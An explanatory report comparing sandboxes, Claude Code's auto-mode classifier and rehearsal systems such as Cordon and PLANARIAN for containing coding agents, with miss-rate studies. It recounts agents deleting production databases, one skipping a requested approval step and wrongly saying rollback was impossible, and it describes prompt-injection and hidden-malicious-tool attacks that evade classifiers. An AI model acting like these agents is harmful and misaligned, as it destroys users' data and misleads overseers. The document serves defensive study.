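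When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, a person or a classifier decides whether to allow this, or the command runs without review. If the user has written a rule to avoid routine prompts for a command, that rule also approves running it outside the sandbox. Anthropic provides a strict setting that removes the option to rerun commands outside the sandbox, and the policy above needs something like it.

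The third call is an edit to the project's build script. The agent adds a step that deletes old files, but names the wrong folder. The sandbox allows the edit because the script is inside the project. The login tests don't use the script, so the mistake goes unnoticed. The next morning the programmer runs the build from her own terminal, which has no sandbox, and the script deletes a folder of her work.

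The sandbox worked as designed in all three cases. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for a code editor with a built-in agent, warns that a malicious agent could exploit the same gap, because programs outside the sandbox may run files that the agent was allowed to write. It advises programmers to review the agent's changes before recording them in Git. The programmer could also run her builds in the sandbox. Forbidding all changes to build scripts would be safer still, but it would prevent the agent from doing any job that requires such a change.

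### What the limits cost

Setting up a process sandbox on a Mac takes very little work, because Seatbelt comes with the system. On Linux the user may have to install bubblewrap, and recent versions of Ubuntu block it until the user adds a security profile. Containers require more effort. Scott Logic observes that moving an existing development environment into a container can be straightforward or practically impossible, depending on how complicated the environment is.

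The policy then needs maintenance, since each new library site or outside service needs another entry. Claude Code reduces this work in its automatic mode by letting the agent name the hosts a command needs. A classifier reviews the hosts along with the command, and permission to reach them ends when the command finishes. This keeps the permanent list short, but part of the boundary then depends on a probabilistic check.

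Some tasks fail even when the policy permits them. Most database drivers and the remote-login program ssh don't use the proxy, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to a permitted host. Docker, the most common container software, doesn't work there at all, and the same may be true on a Mac of Terraform, a program for changing cloud infrastructure. The usual remedy is to exempt the program from the sandbox, which gives it the user's full access. But programs that manage databases, servers and cloud infrastructure can do some of the worst damage, so a more specialized proxy or a separate virtual machine may be worth setting up for them.

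Speed is a smaller concern for process sandboxes, which Anthropic describes as low-latency. It lists the main overhead as container startup time in claude.ai's design and a full boot in Cowork's. Adam and colleagues also list running time and memory use as drawbacks of containers and virtual machines, though neither they nor Anthropic give measurements. But a sandbox can also save time that people would otherwise spend approving commands.

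Sandbox support is weaker on Windows. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows and runs commands there unrestricted, so users who want one must use the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a container or a virtual machine. Zed also relies on the Linux subsystem, and its developers warn that a command might write outside its permitted folders when the project is on the Windows drive. They couldn't make this happen in tests, but they don't guarantee it's impossible. Microsoft released a framework for sandboxing agents in June 2026, but Scott Logic reported that it was still experimental a month later.

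Isolation can also interfere with other defenses. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but concedes that reading logs afterward is not the same as live monitoring.

The last drawback is that users may lose patience with restrictions and turn them off. Adam and colleagues expect this to happen quickly with blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox with no network access. They give no data on how many users do it, but the incentive is clear. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and users can exempt a program that fails in it by adding one line to a settings file. Zed's developers say they chose defaults that balance security with convenience for this reason. A moderate sandbox may therefore prevent more damage than a strict one, because users are more likely to leave it on.

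Even so, practitioners increasingly accept these drawbacks. Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026), from another software consultancy, calls sandboxing "a sensible default". OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends it to developers partly because it gives an agent a convenient place to keep files, run commands and resume unfinished work.

### Testing the boundary before each run

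A sandbox can be missing without anyone noticing. If a required component isn't installed, Claude Code by default runs its commands without the sandbox. Zed may do the same on Linux, with a warning in the tool's output that might go unread during an unattended run. In both products, the agent has a working shell with or without the sandbox, and the task may finish normally.

Anthropic also offers its sandbox as a separate program that can enclose all of Claude Code. If the user's settings file is missing, this program starts with a strict default policy that blocks the network and most file writes. That is the safer way to fail, but the policy still isn't the one the user wrote, so Anthropic warns users in its guide, "Don't take a clean start as proof your settings loaded."

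The sandbox is worth testing at the start of every run because its boundary may have changed since the last one. The user may have permanently approved a new host, or an update may have changed how the software reads a setting. A project downloaded from somebody else can bring its own settings, some of which can loosen Claude Code's sandbox unless an administrator or the user has locked it. Credentials can also be exposed, because if Claude Code can't find the secret part of a file it is supposed to hide, it leaves the whole file readable by default.

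The test can be short. For the policy above, the harness would have the agent's tools try to write a file in the home folder, read a dummy credential there and connect to a host that isn't on the list. All three attempts should fail. The harness should also have the tools try one permitted action of each kind, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass the first three checks and then stop the agent from doing its task. If any result is wrong, the run shouldn't start.

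Tests of the sandbox have to go through the agent's own tools. Anthropic points out that a command typed by the user in Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't test it. *Secure agent setup*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, makes verification a separate step after installation. Repeating that step before each run would also catch later changes.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its cybersecurity tests had been connected to the internet. Because of a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the tests, the company had believed there was no connection and had told Claude so. Claude broke into real organizations, taking them for part of the exercise. One attempt to reach an outside address before each run would probably have exposed the mistake.

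Such a test can detect only the faults it was written to check for. It would detect an open network or a readable key, but a sandbox that passes may still contain a flaw that a capable model could find during the task.

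## The argument for judging each action instead

A sandbox applies the same rules whether or not the user wants what the agent is about to do. If a programmer asks an agent to cancel her job on a shared computing cluster, the agent needs permission to cancel jobs, and that permission may well cover her colleagues' jobs too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was given this request, searched the cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. File and network rules can't prevent this mistake, because the right and wrong cancellations use the same command on the same machine and differ only in whose job it is and what the user meant.

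The rival view is that each action should be compared with the request before it runs. Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in Claude Code in March 2026, uses an action classifier to do this. Anthropic supplied much of the argument for fixed limits, and it has also made the most developed case for an alternative.

Part of the case for judging each action is that sandboxes need upkeep and cause lost work, which is why Anthropic calls them safe but high-maintenance. Asking a person, the older alternative, has a different weakness.

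### Approval becomes a habit

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may often do so because they dislike the design rather than because they see a danger, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that people read what they approve when the decision is big enough to interest them.

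Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the text of a permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also became less alert. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

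The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer whose database is at stake. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about subtle mistakes.

Combining the two checks would have blocked few additional commands. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. If they had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who has become used to approving commands is a poor second check on a classifier, so a company that wants human judgment should ask for it rarely.

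Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes production changes by hand, so the manual sessions may include more work that could cause serious harm.

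A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Anthropic's documentation allows this mode only in isolated environments such as containers, but probably not all of those sessions run in one. The case for a classifier is strongest here, because the realistic alternative is no check at all. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skip the checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

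### More work, and access that can widen

Anthropic reports that auto mode also gets more done, with users at business customers that have adopted it shipping about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic doesn't describe a control group for the 25% figure, and programmers who adopt new tools early may already have been more productive. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

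Supporters of this view can also expect the check to improve without any work by its users. Anthropic can replace the judging model, and has already moved the default from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, whereas a list of permitted hosts stays the same when models improve. Anthropic can also correct weaknesses centrally. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a second set Anthropic never received. On the second set, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

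If such gains continue, a deployer could let agents do more with each version of the classifier. But a result on one set of tasks may not carry over to another, which is also a problem for anyone who trusts a model because of its record.

### How auto mode handles a tool call

Auto mode begins by suspending some of the user's own rules. A rule that permits every Python program, for instance, would let the agent run almost any code without review, so it has no effect until the user leaves auto mode. Claude Code then takes each call through a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

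1. The user's remaining rules apply first. A matching rule usually settles the matter by blocking the call, allowing it or making Claude Code ask the user.
2. Claude Code allows reading, and edits inside the project folder, without further review. The exceptions include edits to Git's internal files and to the agent's own settings.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

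An agent fixing a login bug can therefore read the code and edit the faulty function without review. The classifier reviews the test run and the message to the colleague, unless a rule has already decided whether to allow them. Like the sandbox in the earlier example, auto mode would allow the mistaken edit to a build script.

For each call it reviews, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of the agent's tools, which keeps a prompt injection on a web page from reaching it directly. If the injection leads the agent to send a file of passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can recognize that the user never asked for this without seeing the page.

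Because of this omission, if the user never mentioned a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found its number in a list or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation after trying the alternatives. When it added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. When it supplied only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since made some small exceptions. For example, before running a command that could discard work not yet committed to Git, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

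The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Calls it doesn't flag run immediately. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the false-alarm rate was 8.5% with the first stage alone and 0.4% with the full process. Over 200 harmless calls, those rates would average 17 interruptions and fewer than one, respectively.

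But the second stage can only release calls that the first would have stopped, and some of those calls are dangerous. The second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its user's request, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent keeps working. It receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the refusal. The user can lift many blocks by naming the exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite a branch's shared history if the user asks for that, but not if the user only asks it to clean up the repository. The user can't lift blocks that come from a stricter category of Anthropic's rules, which includes a rule against sending out secrets.

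After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, if a run had no user to ask, Claude Code ended it at that limit. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it weakens what Anthropic had described as the backstop against an agent that repeatedly tries to do something its user wouldn't want.

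Unlike the classifier, the agent reads tool results, so a separate probe scans them first. If something looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to the text the agent receives.

### Miss rates from 6% to 81%

The 17% figure is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for actions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to it.

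Auto mode did much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test from April, where it allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The test used 128 requests to delete old branches of code, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files, which varied in how vague they were, how many targets they might cover and how much was at stake. For each request, a fixed policy determined which targets the user had authorized. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then worked on the requests in containers with imitation tools. It attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

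| Tester | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, for Anthropic | Synthetic attacks, after improvements to the classifier | 7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 unauthorized actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |

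Some of the gap comes from actions the classifier never reviewed. In the test environments, the lists of jobs and stored files were kept as files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the tool it expected, it often edited the list directly, and auto mode allows such edits without review. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Anthropic exempts them because programmers can inspect edits through version control. That is sensible for source code, but not for a file that controls a running system.

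But this is the smaller cause, since the classifier still missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorized actions that did reach it. The larger cause is the kind of case tested. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that the user's job and somebody else's might differ by a few characters. To tell them apart, the classifier would often need the tool results that Anthropic withholds from it. By contrast, the commands in the tester study were obviously dangerous. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterward, so they couldn't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

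One of the test's four tasks, deleting stored files, skewed the result. It produced 78 of the misses, and without it the miss rate falls to 64%. The researchers used a Claude model to label the actions, though a human who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has changed the classifier's model and rules since April. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure with Anthropic's 17% or applying it to ordinary work.

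Still, stricter settings might not have helped, because the classifier already blocked 32% of the authorized actions it reviewed. The agent safely completed 29.7% of the tasks with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. So when the danger depended on exactly which target the user meant, judging each action provided little of its supposed main advantage over fixed rules.

A classifier can also lack information about what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, and in another it deletes the source code, because the project's build file determines what the command does. The researchers tested auto mode on 102 tasks with destructive code hidden in a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, and 62.7% ended in harm. They used other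 companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the result is evidence about auto mode's design, not about Anthropic's models.

Wu and colleagues also tried a different reviewer that read the whole conversation but had no information about the command's effects. Harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. A reviewer that can't distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

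Auto mode's results on prompt injection look much better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks or other added safeguards, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09%, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, not against auto mode.

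In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he doubts that the result settles the matter and wants more independent confirmation. He worries about a malicious software package whose instructions ask the agent to run a program that looks like routine test preparation but steals data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could protect against this attack, which is similar to the hidden code in Wu and colleagues' tasks.

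### Twenty dangerous commands

An 89% block rate applies to each dangerous command separately. If the classifier's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 dangerous commands gets through is about 90% (1 − 0.89²⁰). With six commands, the chance is about 50%. The testers in Anthropic's study would have let through about 17 of the 20, compared with about two for the classifier.

If one tool call in 10,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), a company would reach about 20 dangerous calls after 1,000 sessions of 200 calls each, which might be sooner than it expects.

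Real misses probably aren't independent. If an agent makes the same mistake 20 times, a classifier that recognizes it once will probably recognize it every time. In the extreme case, where it catches either all 20 or none, the chance that anything passes is only 11%. That chance moves back toward 90% as the commands become more varied, and an attacker has reason to vary them. The limit on consecutive refusals helps because an agent that makes only dangerous attempts gets three before auto mode pauses. At an 11% miss rate, it has about a 30% chance of getting one through. In runs with no user to ask, where the limit no longer ends the run, it may get many more attempts.

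### Where a classifier can replace a limit

A classifier reduces how often a dangerous action takes effect, while a sandbox reduces the damage when one does. The earlier worked example shows how far a classifier can reduce the need for a sandbox. Limits on the agent that maintains a customer database were worth their cost if it failed more than about once in five million tasks. If a classifier stops 89% of the failures and its refusals cost nothing, the break-even rate rises to about one in 550,000. To show that the agent's rate is lower, the company would need more than 1.6 million tasks in which the agent never even proposed a ruinous change. That would still take more than four years at 1,000 tasks a day, so the company should keep the limits.

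For the agent that emails a list of customers, the break-even rate rises from about one in 10,000 to one in 1,100. The company could then collect enough evidence in three or four days and might reasonably let the classifier replace the limit. This assumes the dangerous actions are the obvious kind. At the 81% miss rate from the ambiguous requests, the classifier would barely change either result.

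Anthropic's advice is consistent with this division. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, continued to recommend isolated environments for auto mode, and Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its documentation describes the sandbox and auto mode as separate controls that users can combine. A boundary that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

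The classifier needs some upkeep too. By default it trusts only the project folder and the places the project already sends its code. A company has to describe its other repositories, storage and internal services, or the classifier will block routine work. The company can write these descriptions in ordinary prose, which is probably easier than maintaining a sandbox policy.

Anthropic's showcase customers don't rely on the classifier alone. According to Vorwerck, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright. Gusto, a business software company, routes its agents' traffic to outside tools through a proxy that narrows their permissions. One of its engineers switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages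 to other people.

The two views still conflict over default settings. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions normally start in auto mode on every plan, while the sandbox is off by default. So for a user who changes no settings, the classifier replaces the sandbox, whatever Anthropic recommends.

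## The argument for rehearsing a plan before it touches real state

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing," but it did not show him the deletion first.

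The agent had access to this database, so a sandbox built around its permissions would have allowed the deletion. A classifier might have caught it, but only if it could predict from the command what would be lost. Advocates of rehearsal would have made the agent first try its plan where it could do no harm.

### Would a rehearsal have shown the damage?

In Lemkin's case, running the plan on a copy of the database and counting the records before and after would almost certainly have revealed the data loss. But Lemkin had already asked for a simple kind of rehearsal, a list of changes to approve, and the agent skipped it. A rehearsal protects the data only if software outside the agent requires it.

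The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback wouldn't work. He recovered the data himself, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Replit's chief executive then announced a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development databases from production databases, which hold a product's live data. That separation is a fixed limit that would have prevented the deletion without any rehearsal.

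Two cases from 2026 are better documented, because people directly involved published their own accounts. In February, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* in his newsletter, alexeyondata. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build it again. He noticed a long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete the duplicates.

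Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old state file to his new computer. He didn't notice when the agent replaced the current file with the old one, which described the live platform for his DataTalks.Club courses. The agent then ran Terraform's command for destroying everything the file described. This deleted the platform's database and network, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see, and they restored the database 24 hours later.

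Terraform can list what a command would delete before running it, and that list would have included the production database. Grigorev saw the agent announce the command and let it go ahead because Terraform had created the duplicates, so it seemed logical to remove them with Terraform. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

In April, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole Railway account, and used it to delete a storage volume. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an older interface that deleted the volume at once. The outage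 lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later recovered the data and added the delay to the older interface.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was working in staging, a test version of the product, when it ran into a credentials problem. The agent wrote afterward that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but a dry run that listed the volume's contents would have shown that such a guess was wrong. A token that worked only in staging would also have prevented the deletion, so this case supports fixed limits at least as strongly as it supports rehearsal.

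Grigorev's case is better evidence for rehearsal, because he wanted the agent to delete real infrastructure and it needed the access to do so. It also shows that the argument doesn't depend on distrust. Grigorev had every reason to protect his own platform, but he let the command run because he didn't know what the state file now contained. Making a model more trustworthy doesn't give it that knowledge. A careful agent might check before it deletes, but it's the check that prevents the loss, and a harness can require every agent to do one.

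These accidents still happen with newer models. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. We can't tell from such reports how often this happens, because few people write about database changes that go well.

### What each kind of rehearsal can reveal

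Rehearsals differ mainly in where they get information about a plan's effects. The PocketOS deletion is a useful test case because the crucial fact was in Railway's systems and the agent apparently didn't have it.

| Kind of rehearsal | Source of the predicted effects | What it would probably have revealed at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan, reviewed before execution | The agent's own description | An unrequested deletion, described as affecting only staging |
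| Dry run | The tool, reading the live system | The production data on the volume, if the interface had offered a dry run |
| Run on a shadow copy | Real commands acting on copied state | An empty production database, if the copy included Railway's volumes |
| Run against imitated tools | A language model that plays the part of each tool | That this agent may delete things unasked, but not what the volume held |
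| Forecast | A model that predicts the result of an action | The loss, if the model had the right information about Railway's volumes |

A written plan takes the least work of these. It shows what the agent intends to do, and users reject enough plans to suggest that they read them. But it can include only the steps that the agent has thought of so far. The PocketOS agent decided on the deletion partway through a routine task, so a plan approved at the start wouldn't have mentioned it. Planning modes therefore need software that blocks any action outside the approved plan until someone approves a new one. That software can also fail, and Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how its planning mode enforced its limits.

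A dry run uses data from the real system. Terraform compares the infrastructure a user has described with its own records and with what exists in the cloud, then lists what it would create, change or delete. Railway's dashboard collects changes into a list for the user to review before they take effect. But each tool's developer has to build the feature, and each dry run covers only one tool. A dry run also starts from the present state, so it can't easily show the effect of a step that depends on an earlier one the agent hasn't taken yet.

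A run on a shadow copy can cover several steps, and it shows what a command does, regardless of what its text suggests. The effect of Wu and colleagues' clean-up command depends on the project, so the harness would run it on a copy and check which files disappeared.

The copy has to be completely separate from the live files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave his original files alone. One of the test copies contained 614 links to live folders. When the agent cleaned out the copy, the deletion followed the links and removed 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. It also destroyed the Git history needed to restore them. The story rests on a Reddit post that is no longer available, so the details are hard to confirm.

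Some tools, such as a bank's payment system, have no copy that an agent can practice on. ToolEmu, a research system from 2023, was an early attempt to solve this by having a language model imitate the tools. The model reads a tool's description and the agent's call, then makes up a plausible result, and the agent continues as if the tool had run. This lets researchers look for dangerous behavior without building every tool. However, because the model also makes up details such as what is in the bank account, ToolEmu is better suited to testing an agent before deployment than to checking a specific plan for a specific company.

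Forecasting checks a plan without running it. Before each call, a model predicts how the state would change, and the harness compares the prediction with what the user asked for. Unlike a classifier's verdict, a forecast makes a specific claim, such as "this will delete 40 records," so the deployer can measure how often forecasts are wrong by comparing them with what happens when the calls run. But if the model has the same mistaken information as the agent, it will probably forecast that the plan is safe.

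### Holding a whole task until someone has checked it

Steps that are harmless one at a time can also cause damage in combination. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats everything an agent does for one task as a single unit and checks it before any of it takes effect. The idea comes from databases, which have long grouped changes into transactions that take effect together or not at all.

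Cordon intercepts each tool call when the harness would normally carry it out. If the agent writes or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a copy of the workspace called shadow state. The agent's later reads use this copy, so it can build on its own work without changing the real files.

To run a command, Cordon copies the real folder, adds the changes made so far, and runs the command on the copy in a sandbox that has no network access by default. It then records which files the command created, altered or deleted, so it can find effects that aren't stated in the command's text.

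Cordon puts external actions, such as messages, in an outbox instead of sending them. Each entry records the destination, the content and whether the action has the necessary approval. Each also has a key that keeps Cordon from sending the same message twice if it crashes and restarts.

Cordon also records lineage, meaning which result came from which. If the agent reads a file, summarizes it and puts the summary in an email, the record links the email to the file.

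At the end, Cordon checks the changes, the held actions and the lineage together. Its rule for committing a task T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

E stands for the external effects, W for the local writes and D for the local deletions. Cordon may commit the task only if the task is valid, its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still reverse every local change. A task is valid if it satisfies the constraints Cₜ, which are the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the system's policy. If the check fails, Cordon discards the local changes and cancels the held actions.

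The subscript t, for time, matters because a user may change her mind or withdraw a permission while the agent is working. Cordon applies the constraints in force when the task is about to commit, which avoids the problem Saltzer and Schroeder saw in relying on an earlier check.

The second and third conditions are bookkeeping, which software can do reliably. The first is harder because it depends on a correct policy, as Adam and colleagues' sandboxes did. But Cordon applies its policy to effects that have already occurred in the copy, so the policy's author doesn't have to predict what every command might do.

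### From a log to a Slack message

Chen and colleagues illustrate the system with an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads application logs, which happen to contain an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a service. It runs commands to summarize the failures, writes a note about the repair, and prepares a message to the team on the workplace chat service Slack. Each call is reasonable by itself, but if the summary includes the key, everyone in the channel will see it when the message is sent.

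A check on each call would probably approve all of them. A filter on outgoing messages could search for the key, but it might miss a version that the agent had encoded or shortened. Cordon records the path from the log to the summary to the message. Its policy forbids sending anything derived from a secret to a destination that isn't authorized to receive it, so Cordon holds the message even if the key no longer appears there word for word.

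The same rule could hold back a harmless message. If the agent had written only that a disk was full, that sentence would still come from a log with a key in it. Lineage records a text's source, but what matters is whether the text reveals the secret.

Tracing lineage through a language model is also difficult. A model that has read ten results may draw on any of them in its next sentence. Linking the sentence to all ten is cautious, but it would eventually link almost everything the agent writes to some secret it has seen. A deployer would have to find out how many false alarms this causes in its own work.

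### Forty-five risky tasks

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which an unprotected agent broke the policy every time. The tasks combined nine categories of existing defense with five kinds of risk, including writes to sensitive files, leaks of secrets and deletions of many files at once. Stand-ins for the existing defenses stopped the harmful effect in 14 tasks, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 tasks before it was committed.

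One of the tasks shows why a sandbox alone can fail. A clean-up command stayed inside a folder the agent was allowed to change, so file permissions would not block it. Cordon ran the command on the copy, then discarded the copy because the command had deleted more files than the policy permitted. The same check would catch the build script from the earlier example, which deletes the wrong folder, if the agent ran the build as part of its task.

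This result is weak evidence of how Cordon compares with rival defenses, because the researchers built both the test tasks and the stand-ins for those defenses. They chose the kinds of failure that Cordon was designed to catch, and their stand-ins may be weaker than the products they represent. They also seem to have run each task against only one of the nine stand-ins, so the figure of 14 is an average over separate defenses. A company that combined a sandbox with an output filter and a classifier might do much better.

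The score of 45 out of 45 is encouraging for Cordon itself, but it is little evidence about false alarms, because all the tasks were risky and a system that blocked everything would have scored the same. The researchers partly addressed this by testing selected tasks from two standard benchmarks of ordinary work. The agent succeeded at 90% of the τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and completed all the Terminal-Bench tasks either way. Cordon evidently doesn't obstruct ordinary tasks in general, but it is still unknown how often it would stop a harmless task that resembles a risky one, such as a large deletion the user wants.

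Even for tasks just like those in the test, 45 successes in a row are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%, by the reasoning applied earlier to an agent's record.

The added time depended mostly on approvals. The researchers ran the 45 tasks without Cordon, then with it under three policies for answering its requests. The table also gives the number of tokens, the units of text the model reads and writes.

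| Policy | Mean time per task | Change | Tokens for all 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.6 seconds | – | 1.89 million |
| Approve every request | 31.4 seconds | +22.7% | 1.36 million |
| Approve some, reject others | 31.1 seconds | +21.8% | 1.45 million |
| Reject risky requests | 23.6 seconds | −7.5% | 1.42 million |

Excluding the wait for approvals, Cordon shortened the tasks by 24.6% to 27.9%. The difference implies that an approval took about 12 seconds on average when every request received one. If a person needed a minute to read a set of proposed changes, the task would take about three times as long as it does without Cordon.

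Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to tasks that Cordon cut short before the agent could do more unsafe work. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent used the fewest tokens under the policy that approved everything. To the extent that it is right, ordinary tasks wouldn't benefit, because Cordon would have no unsafe work to cut short. They would still run more slowly because of the bookkeeping, which took 22% to 24% of the running time in these tests.

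In 15 trials of undoing failed work, Cordon rolled back local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the interrupted task could resume every time. Git's ordinary commands for restoring files took 11 to 12 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences behind, so the task could never resume. Adding a command that removes leftover files let the task resume in 12 of 15 trials. The other three trials failed because the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git doesn't fully record. Leftover files and permissions could well cause trouble later, which matters more than a difference of a few milliseconds that nobody would notice.

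Cordon's guarantees cover only tools whose effects it can observe. It blocks calls from other tools or records that they crossed its boundary. It can't take back a message once it has released it.

Holding an action also delays the reply. Suppose an agent must book a flight and then enter the booking number in a calendar. The airline won't issue a number while the request sits in an outbox, so the agent must either send the request halfway through the task or carry on with a made-up number. Holding actions works well for messages at the end of a task, but less well when the agent needs the reply.

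### Acting first and keeping a way back

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by letting supported actions happen and recording how to undo them. It saves the agent's files and running programs together with the agent's place in the sequence of calls to outside services. If something goes wrong, a user, the harness or the agent can return to the saved state.

The local part resembles other snapshots, but it stores only what has changed since the last one. For outside services, the agent's calls go through a proxy that prepares a compensating action, an operation that reverses the call. For example, before an agent deletes rows from a database, the proxy saves a copy of them. It also records which rows each operation adds. To roll back, the proxy works through the operations in reverse order, restoring what the agent deleted or changed and removing what the agent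 added. The proxy refuses any request it can't reverse.

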